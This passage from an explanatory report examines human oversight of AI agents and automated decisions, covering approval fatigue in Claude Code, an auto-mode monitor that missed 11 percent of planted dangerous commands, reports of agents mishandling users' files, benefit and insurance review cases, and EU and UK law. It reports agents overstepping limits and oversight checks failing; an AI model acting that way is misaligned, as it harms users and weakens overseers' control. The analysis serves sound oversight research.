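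The best data on how people supervise agents concern programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses how people used Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, versus 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes at the peak in early January.

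Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. But the figures don't measure how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, which would explain part of the difference in how often users interrupt.

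A later experiment tested whether people notice danger when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that an outside firm had recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the rest approved it. An automated check called auto mode caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

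The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But these limitations do not easily explain so large a gap. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out it would still miss 11 percent, and he wants more independent evidence that it resists attacks by outsiders. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers that month, so the share of unsupervised sessions has probably risen since the earlier study.

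Other evidence suggests why people approve so many agent actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a short command but not the hidden script it would run. Some reports involved both problems.

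*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Some systems use past approvals to decide what to allow in future, so a user who clicked "yes" 50 times without reading could end up letting the agent do something they would have refused.

### Confirming what nobody can undo

Agents can ask fewer and better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan, or ask only when the agent tries to leave a restricted area. Some also let the user edit an action before approving it. Approving a plan takes less time than approving each action, but the user has to foresee what the plan will involve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) raises a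 similar problem with rules set beforehand, which may not fit a later situation.

A more selective approach is to ask the user for confirmation only when a mistake would be permanent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would need four confirmations, few enough for someone to read properly. However, Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so an agent working as a secretary would need confirmation many times an hour. Its user would have to pick out the important messages, such as one with a manuscript attached, from routine ones, such as one confirming a lunch date.

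Undo functions further reduce the number of confirmations needed. Nobody can reliably recall an email once someone has read it, but the software can wait ten minutes before sending it. The delay creates a veto window, which helps only if the user checks the outbox in time. Purchases are often easier to reverse, since people in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. An agent's mistaken purchase may therefore do less lasting damage than a mistaken email, even though the email costs nothing to send.

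*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The paper argues that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough when an irreversible act would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases, it argues, providers should offer confirmation before high-impact actions, undo functions where possible, and adjustable limits on what the agent does alone. The paper does not read Article 14 as requiring approval of every action, because the required measures must be appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

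Nannini and colleagues suggest that an agent waiting for approval hold only the steps that depend on the unapproved one. An agent preparing a business trip could wait for permission to buy the flight while it continues to collect documents for the meeting. A slow answer then delays less of the work, so users have less reason to turn the confirmations off.

They also argue that providers should enforce limits outside the AI model. An agent that only summarises email needs permission to read it, not to send or delete it. If the agent can delete messages, telling it not to is weak protection, much like Knight's unconnected $2 million limit.

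Article 14 would probably not cover the secretary agent, because an agent that manages its user's email usually doesn't count as high-risk, while one that screens job applicants does. Nannini and colleagues find that no general EU safety law requires providers to prevent such an email agent from harming people. They think the product safety regulation probably does not cover software sold without a physical product, and the Cyber Resilience Act deals with security against attacks, not with harm from an agent that works as designed.

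### When the person harmed is someone else

Only the agent's user gets confirmation prompts and undo buttons. The student who cannot get a meeting and the collaborator whose manuscript has spread have neither, although they bear most of the harm.

Baum and colleagues say that both should be able to demand an answer from the research leader, because her role requires her to protect their interests. She cannot refuse merely because she cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. She might show that the decision was right, explain why she wasn't to blame for a mistake, or apologise. The student could insist on an answer more easily at a university whose complaints procedure covers decisions by a supervisor's agent.

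The student must first learn that an agent was involved, since its refusal may look just like one from a busy supervisor. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI extends to those who receive an agent's messages, though they admit that identifying everyone affected is difficult. They also cite Spain's data protection authority, which said in February 2026 guidance that an organisation remains legally responsible for how its agents handle personal data.

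The right under EU data protection law to contest a solely automated decision may not help much, because one declined meeting probably has no legal or similarly significant effect. Ten could leave a student without supervision for a term, but the student would have to show that together they amounted to one significant decision.

A practical improvement would be to borrow from the exchanges' procedure, in which the other side of a disputed trade receives notice and knows whom to contact. When an agent refuses a request, it could likewise disclose that it wrote the refusal and offer a way to reach the research leader. The agent would have to escalate any message sent that way and could not decline it by itself. Salespeople would use the route too, so she would probably restrict it to people she already knows. A stranger harmed by the agent would then still have no way to reach her.

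## Do reviewers control a decision when no deadline presses?

People who approve an AI agent's commands one after another have only moments for each. A reviewer who checks benefit decisions a month before they take effect may also have little time for each one. A case can wait up to a month, but how long the reviewer spends on it depends on how many other cases are waiting.

### A month to decide, two minutes to look

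Suppose a benefits office receives 1,200 automated decisions a day, each of which takes effect after a month. After meetings, phone calls and breaks, each reviewer has 300 minutes a day for checking them. The office then needs:

reviewers = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ minutes per reviewer per day

| Minutes per case | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 120 |

If the office employs eight reviewers, each case gets two minutes on average. Giving every case two months instead of one would not change this, because 1,200 new cases would still arrive each day. A longer wait helps with a busy week or a missing document, but it doesn't raise the average review time.

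If the eight reviewers insisted on ten minutes per case, they would finish 240 a day and the backlog would grow by 960 cases a day. After 20 working days, 19,200 cases would be waiting. With an approval gate, claimants would wait longer and longer for an answer, while with a veto window, decisions would start to take effect before anybody had looked at them.

The office could also concentrate on the most serious cases. If one decision in ten would stop a family's income, the eight reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of those 120 cases and let the other 1,080 through unchecked. This might well prevent more harm than spending two minutes on every case. But the 1,080 would then be fully automated decisions, which the law treats differently.

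### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported on a system called PXDX at the health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether Cigna accepted the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor signed the refusal, and could sign many at once. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

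At that speed, 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of work. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. No outside event forced the doctors to hurry.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine claims and did not use AI. It also said nobody went without care because of the system, since the review took place after treatment.

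This reply has some merit, because if Cigna's list is medically sound, experts could have spent weeks on it before a computer applied it in an instant. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, because nobody can find out in 1.2 seconds whether a patient is an exception. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay after the treatment also still owes the bill. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, so appeals would have exposed few of the mistakes doctors missed.

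### Profiles that staff left alone

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could change the category, but they questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's decisions, according to a 2019 article published by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, attributes this partly to excessive workloads. Advisers also had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

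*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), adds that the advisers were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change. During the pilot, a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Only advisers who disagreed with the computer might have to explain why.

A low rate of changes doesn't prove that the advisers were careless. They could have corrected nearly every mistake if the algorithm was wrong about one person in 200, but they missed at least 90 percent of the mistakes if it was wrong about one in ten. The advisers' own accounts of their work are stronger evidence. These accounts also suggest that a lighter workload would not have been enough, because an adviser with more time still couldn't correct a profile if the manager had forbidden it.

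### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human reviewer, so it matters what counts as involvement. European guidelines quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens require oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".

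In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the restriction harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan but leaves the lending decision to the lender. According to the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), the court ruled that Article 22 applies if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human makes the final decision. A bank therefore cannot avoid the article just by having an employee sign every refusal that a low score produces. The ruling does not specify how much an employee must add before the outcome no longer depends "mainly" on the score.

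The UK has moved in the other direction. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system from 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

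British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
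- take account of the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, since the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The ICO therefore asks for more than the philosophical account of meaningful human control, under which good design and a well-informed designer can provide enough control.

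Under this guidance, the invented office's 1,080 unchecked decisions would count as solely automated. A British office could usually make them if it provided the safeguards, while an office in the EU would probably need a law authorising them. The British approach gives organisations less reason to employ reviewers for show. But it relies more on people challenging decisions, and tens of thousands of people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud never challenged theirs.

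The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used for credit and benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

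These duties do not apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the postponement became law in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, a European claimant who wants a real review must rely mostly on data protection and administrative law.

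None of these laws sets a minimum review time, and the ICO's list does not mention time. Still, the list's last criterion implies that a review must take some time, because nobody can weigh the relevant facts of a medical claim in 1.2 seconds.

### Time, authority, information and competence

Two data protection authorities have tried to say what a reviewer needs in practice. The Dutch authority published its consultation document in March 2025 and a final version that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version calls for manageable workloads and genuine authority to override decisions. The EDPS followed its September 2025 report with *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

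| | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consultation document | EDPS, report and checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for the decision in question; daily quotas may prevent this | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions |
| Authority | Freedom to overrule the algorithm without punishment for mistakes | An explicit power to override decisions and to halt the whole system |
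| Information | Access to the algorithm's data and to relevant facts it lacks | Plain-language reasons for each decision, with a confidence score |
| Competence | The skill to make the decision, and a general understanding of the algorithm | Expertise in the field, and training that includes known failures |

Neither authority recommends a fixed time per case. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. The Dutch document suggests asking how long reviewers usually take and comparing this with what is at stake. An organisation should measure review times in a trial before it starts using the algorithm, so that it can hire enough people.

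Authority can also fail for trivial reasons. In one of the Dutch document's examples, software flags an employee to a manager as underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the alert concerns the wrong person and needs no more time to think, but has never received instructions for correcting the system.

The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override. This could expose a system that often goes wrong, but a record of their changes frightened the Polish advisers, and the Dutch authority acknowledges that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning an algorithm. Disagreeing would be less risky if organisations also recorded when reviewers agreed with the system and asked them to justify some of those decisions.

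Both authorities also suggest planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them. Suppose managers slip 50 wrong decisions into a month's work, with safeguards so that none reaches a real claimant, and reviewers catch ten. They have caught 20 percent. If they also correctly overturned 60 real decisions that month:

estimated real errors = 60 ÷ 0.20 = 300

Reviewers would then have missed about 240 errors. This estimate assumes that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. It is still far more informative than the number of overrides alone, from which a reader might conclude that the system made only 60 mistakes.

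### What a reviewer needs besides time

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner calls a process "quasi-automation" if a person takes part but has little real influence. He studied self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger data, and content moderation at Facebook. The moderators typically had a few seconds for each post, poor pay and no legal or technical qualifications. Wagner concluded that Facebook involved them partly to suggest human agency where there was very little.

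His criteria for distinguishing real from nominal agency include the time a person has for each decision and their qualifications, access to information and authority to change the result. He also asks what liability they face, what support they get and how far they have to adapt to the machine. Strength on one criterion does not make up for weakness on another. Cigna's doctors were well qualified and had the authority to approve a claim, but they couldn't use their expertise or authority in 1.2 seconds.

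Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that it is effective only if the person responsible for it meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
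- **Self-control:** they can decide on that action and carry it out, which requires them to be able to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

A shortage of time can undermine epistemic access and self-control, though time is not a separate condition. A hurried caseworker doesn't read the payroll record that contradicts the software, and a tired one reads it without taking it in. More time would help both, but it would do little for the Polish advisers who lacked causal power because their managers had forbidden changes.

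Having more time also does not correct a reviewer's intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Under such a target, an employee who finished early had a reason to process more notices rather than check them more carefully.

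Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. A reviewer too rushed to understand a case therefore deserves less blame than the managers who set the workload. In practice, though, the reviewer often gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

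### Do reviewers catch errors and bias?

A 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct biased recommendations. According to the EDPS, the field experiments involved 1,400 people making decisions about hiring or lending. Some received no recommendations, and the rest received them from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

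Any law that relies on reviewers to prevent discrimination has a serious problem, because bias is especially hard to detect in single cases. One rejected applicant may look unconvincing for many reasons, and a pattern of bias appears only across hundreds of decisions. A reviewer could spend an hour on each file and still miss it, so auditing the totals seems a better safeguard.

More information doesn't always help either, because an explanation can make a mistake more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS also describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a computer's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate.

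Some evidence is more encouraging. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did spot a machine's errors. They also cite a method that uses human attention more selectively. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. A person chooses among the answers if there are several, and the decision goes ahead automatically if there is only one. For certain tasks, restricting people's choice to the set improved accuracy.

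In the invented office, such a method might settle 960 of the 1,200 daily cases automatically, so the eight reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 240. But the probability holds only on average. Software that doesn't account for ferries may be wrong with high confidence about nearly every parent who came home on one, and it would not send those cases to a reviewer.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* provides the most detailed recent evidence on what review work is like over time. For three months, researchers followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on what the assistant should have done differently.

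The tutors found the workload manageable and had considerable freedom in how they did the work, but they described it as boring, tedious and tiring. One said the problem was that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", not the amount of time it took.

Much of the tutors' frustration came from not knowing whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before they influenced the assistant, so the researchers used them only once, in week nine, to revise its instructions. The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another.

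The researchers added features to the software after two months. Tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to read and share interesting ones with each other, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. The researchers concluded that better software cannot resolve this uncertainty, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave and make sure that corrections reach it.

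The study involved only eight tutors, with much lower stakes than in a benefits office, and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. It does show that a reviewer can have plenty of time and still feel little control. The boredom matters because reviewers who no longer want to read the next case are likely to read it badly. A benefits office could at least tell caseworkers what became of their corrections and whether anyone fixed the rule that made them necessary.

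### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. People are often unable to do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and fail to notice bias. A promise of human oversight can then create a false sense of security and help a government justify an algorithm it should not be using. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the frontline employee instead of the officials who bought the system.

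Suppose the invented office's software decides one case in 20 wrongly, which is 60 cases a day. A minister might refuse to let that software decide alone, but might accept it if told that a person checks every case, even if each check lasts two minutes and catches few of the mistakes.

Some respondents to the Dutch authority's consultation had the same concern. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises their warning that reviewers' involvement can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone to account for it. These respondents also objected to "policy washing", in which officials build political choices into technology and nobody later takes responsibility for them.

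Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting either. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. The EDPS now takes a similar position on one point in its checklist, which states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until it is fixed. But the checklist is voluntary, and an agency whose reviewers seldom intervene could mistake the lack of intervention for proof that the system works.

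One objection to Green is that an agency that rejects an imperfect system may go back to slower decisions with just as many mistakes. The Dutch authority notes that people deciding without an algorithm have their own biases and can struggle to consider every relevant factor at once. This is a good reason to compare the two ways of deciding before choosing, which Green's proposal would encourage, but it does not make a two-minute check more effective.

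Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, and that lawmakers who require oversight need to know what makes it effective. Their four conditions give an agency something specific to test, but meeting them can be expensive. An office that needs 40 reviewers but has money for only eight is likely to keep the eight and still describe their work as oversight.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink proposes that reviewers listen to the person affected, who is often entitled to a hearing, instead of checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* reports that she accepts people are not very good at such checks. At a hearing, for example, a parent could explain in a minute that the family came home by ferry.

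This would also use the office's time better. If one in 20 of the 1,200 claimants each day asked for a hearing, half an hour for each would take 1,800 minutes, or the work of six reviewers. The other two reviewers could examine samples for patterns that no single claimant could see. The office would have to make hearings easy to request and contact the people most likely to miss the letter, because those who stay silent would get no individual review.

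## Can one framework cover both urgent and non-urgent decisions?

A benefits office can hold a hearing before it stops a parent's payments, and the parent can explain there that they came home by ferry, but there is no time for a hearing before a car brakes. The Delft group therefore left urgent and extremely high-stakes decisions to research on meaningful human control. Other researchers have since tried to cover both fast and slow decisions with a single framework, either for overseeing AI or for intervening in it.

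### The case for separate tools

The best argument for keeping the tools separate is that people need exact deadlines, and these differ too much between settings. UN rules require an automated car to wait at least ten seconds for its driver before it starts to slow down, while European data protection law gives an organisation a month to answer a challenge. A framework for both would have to leave out such numbers, even though much of people's protection depends on them.

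A rule that is sensible in one setting can be harmful in another. The stock exchanges' 30-minute deadline for complaints, for example, would be harmful in a benefits office.

But anyone who wants separate tools needs a way to choose which tools apply to which decisions. The Delft group's two criteria are urgency and very high stakes, and some decisions meet only one of them.

### Urgency, stakes and reversibility

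| Decision | How soon it takes effect | Stakes | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine in Amsterdam | Weeks | Usually low | Yes, with a refund |
| Refusal of asylum | Weeks or months, if removal waits for an appeal | Very high | Yes until removal, but perhaps not afterwards |
| Emergency braking | A fraction of a second | High | No |
| Weapon strike | Seconds for a ship's gun, days for a planned air strike | Very high | No |
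| Smart charging of an electric car | Immediately | Low | Mostly, by charging for longer |

A decision's urgency is a poor guide to its stakes. Smart charging is as fast as emergency braking but matters about as much as a parking fine. An asylum refusal is slow, but a mistake can lead to someone's death, as it can with a weapon.

In these five cases the most serious harms are also irreversible, but this isn't a general rule. A bank that sends someone's life savings to the wrong account may be able to return all of it the next day, while software that deletes a holiday photograph may cause a small but permanent harm.

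Reversibility also depends partly on procedure. An appeal against an asylum refusal is of little use to someone already back in the country they fled. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because an Eritrean man in the waiting zone of a Paris airport had no appeal that would automatically suspend his removal.

Reversibility seems a better guide than urgency to when people need protection. They need it before an irreversible decision takes effect, through a pause if the decision can wait or limits set in advance if it can't. An organisation can rely more on correcting mistakes afterwards if the decision is reversible, however quickly it was made.

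### Charging a car in Amsterdam

When Alfrink and colleagues studied smart charging, 452 of Amsterdam's 2,503 public charging stations belonged to a system called Flexpower. It charges cars faster when solar power is available and more slowly around peak times on the electricity grid, so a driver in a hurry may leave with less range. If a car charges for an hour at 6 kilowatts instead of 11, it gets 5 kilowatt-hours less, enough for perhaps 25 kilometres.

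The city, a design agency and several partners developed a screen to explain these decisions to drivers. The experts on the project worried that people would reject a system whose workings they couldn't see. They expected truthful information about its rules to let drivers judge whether it treated them fairly.

The researchers tested a prototype with nine drivers who had come to charge their cars at a fast-charging site. It was a full-size cardboard copy of a charging station with a tablet on top. The tablet listed the current rules, such as priority for shared cars, and how they affected the charging speed. At the end it showed a kind of till receipt. The prototype delivered no electricity, and a researcher changed the screens with a hidden remote control.

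Many of the drivers mistook the rules for options and thought they could choose a better price or a higher speed, or decide whether to let a shared car go first. Some questioned the point of the explanations once they learned that they couldn't change anything. One asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?"

Drivers also had to divide their attention between the explanations and plugging in the car, which most of them started in the wrong order. The first version of the screen showed the charging speed in amperes. One driver said this meant little and asked to see how full the battery was and how long it would take to fill.

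Few drivers minded that software set the speed. One thought it right to have no say when fast charging conflicted with the common interest. The strongest objections were to the priority for shared cars, which none of the nine drove. Yet most said they would look for another charger if they disagreed with a decision, and hardly anyone thought of trying to influence the people who ran the system. Alfrink concludes that drivers need a way to debate the rules with those who set them.

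An override button would address some of the complaints, but it could defeat the purpose of the system. If drivers at all 904 Flexpower charging points drew another 5 kilowatts at the evening peak, the grid would have to supply an extra 4.5 megawatts. The city might instead allow each driver two overrides a month and settle the rule on shared cars through a public consultation open to people without cars. An override would take seconds and the consultation would take months, although both concern the same charging sessions.

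The study was too small to show how common the drivers' reactions are. People at a fast-charging site may also be less patient than those who leave a car at the kerb for the evening. Still, designers could easily repeat the confusion between rules and options elsewhere, for instance by showing a benefits claimant the factors behind a decision without saying which ones the claimant can dispute.

### One framework for oversight

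The framework by Gaube and colleagues developed from a 2025 seminar in Germany, and its 20 authors drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It separates the task that an AI system performs or assists from the task of overseeing it. Both tasks involve people, technology and an organisation, and a weakness in any of these can make oversight fail.

They then divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many outputs and may retrain the software or change how staff use it. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts.

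Overseers in every layer follow the same four steps: they monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. An overseer who can't solve a problem passes it to another layer. For example, a radiologist who keeps finding the same mistake in AI-written reports can correct each report and alert the people who maintain the software.

To monitor well, overseers must have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. These requirements build on the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed.

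Gaube and colleagues wrote a template for describing oversight in these terms and filled it in for four uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring recorded job interviews | A hiring manager ignores a doubtful score and assesses the applicant independently | A technician compares scores across groups and can stop the software | Compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair and can stop the software |
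| Air traffic control | Controllers and supervisors override advice or switch off a faulty function | Experienced controllers and engineers trace the causes of repeated errors | Auditors and safety officers can suspend a system |
| Automated insulin delivery | The patient, or a parent, changes a dose or turns off the automation | Clinicians review the data every three months; manufacturers update the software | Not covered in the example |
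| Reading head scans | A radiologist overrides the software | Senior radiologists and safety teams look for patterns, for instance every month | Regulators can restrict the software or withdraw its approval |

The same three layers fit both hiring and air traffic control because "real-time" means acting before the harm occurs, however long that takes. A hiring manager may have days to disregard a score. Air traffic controllers have much less time because aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but software that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead lets them deal with some conflicts before these become emergencies.

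The framework is most useful for finding where oversight is missing. In emergency braking, nobody can act in the real-time layer, so engineers and regulators have to do more in the other two. In the invented benefits office, the real-time reviewers have two minutes per case and are unlikely to discover that the travel records omit ferries. Somebody who compared a few hundred overturned decisions might notice the omission within a day.

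However, Gaube and colleagues don't specify how good the other layers must be when nobody can act in time. They list how to respond to such cases as an open question, and accept that systems of many interacting AI agents may also need anticipatory oversight. The template has a space for how often overseers monitor and intervene, but none for comparing the time they need with the time they have. An organisation could therefore complete it for a car whose driver needs five seconds to take over but has only two.

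There is also little evidence that using the framework improves oversight. Small groups of its authors completed the template, each for a field they knew. The hiring example revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know before hiring begins. But the groups did not test whether organisations that use the template catch more mistakes or do less harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight.

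### One framework for intervention

In 2017, Albrecht Schmidt and Thomas Herrmann proposed "intervention interfaces" for automated processes that run continuously, such as a car parking itself. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) extends the idea to decisions about individual cases. A system has intervenability if its users can easily see what it is doing, change its behaviour for a limited time and then let it resume.

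An intervention differs from an emergency stop or a permanent change of settings in that it lasts for a limited time. Herrmann gives the example of an assistant that brakes a lorry to avoid a collision. It can brake unnecessarily when cars join the motorway just in front, so some drivers switch it off at junctions, and a few forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time and signal when it came back on. If drivers pressed the button at every junction, that would be a reason to change the assistant itself.

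Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention, each with a version for continuous control and one for separate cases:

| Level | What the user does | Continuous control | Separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects its output | Stops a car from parking until a group of children has passed | Delays a warehouse order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes the output | Drives through a construction site | Enters the special requirements of an emergency |
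| 3 | Changes a rule or threshold for the present situation | Lowers the car's speed in beautiful scenery | Stops treating the delivery of certain goods as a priority |
| 4 | Changes a rule to see what happens | Raises the threshold for a heating alarm | Avoids a route to see whether rush-hour deliveries get faster |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a period in the future | Reduces garden watering for several days | Holds certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
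| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delays several household appliances until the sun is out | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

The levels are ordered from least to most mental effort, which depends mainly on how much planning each level requires. In one case that falls between the two columns, factory monitoring software warns that a pump will soon fail. An operator with a spare pump ready might reject the warning to find out whether it was right. The operator could also raise the alarm threshold, then check old records to see whether the new threshold would have missed any real failures.

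The parallel between the columns helps designers. A caseworker who rejects one decision and a driver who pauses automatic parking both need to know what the system is about to do, how to interrupt it and when it will start again. Herrmann also applies the lesson of the lorry to government. If software wrongly flags nearly everyone with dual citizenship for welfare fraud, the software needs changing, and staff should not have to keep correcting it case by case.

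The levels don't specify how long an intervention takes. A driver with three seconds can manage the first level and perhaps the second, but has no time for an experiment. Deciding whether to press a button may be hard under time pressure, even though pressing it is easy. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and carry out actions and did not test them in experiments.

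Automatic resumption can also be risky in slow cases. At the first level, the system may resume a rejected decision once a deadline has passed, which is reasonable for a warehouse order after a storm. But if a benefits office paused its decision to stop a claimant's payments, but only for 14 days, and took 20 days to consider the claimant's evidence, the payments would stop while the challenge was still open. Suspensive effect avoids this because the pause lasts until somebody settles the challenge.

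Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface, although individual features exist, such as the party mode on a heating system. Interventions are also hard to test in a laboratory, because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. Intervenability is a plausible design idea, but there are no results yet from a working system.

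### Contesting decisions that nobody can delay

The Delft framework covers a system's whole life, so people can dispute an urgent system's rules before it acts and its decisions afterwards, even if no challenge can stop a decision as it is being made.

People disagree about such rules for good reasons. Suppose engineers can choose between two settings for a fleet of cars. The sensitive setting prevents ten collisions with pedestrians a year but causes four rear-end collisions through false alarms. The cautious one prevents seven and causes one:

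sensitive setting: 10 − 4 = 6 fewer collisions

cautious setting: 7 − 1 = 6 fewer collisions

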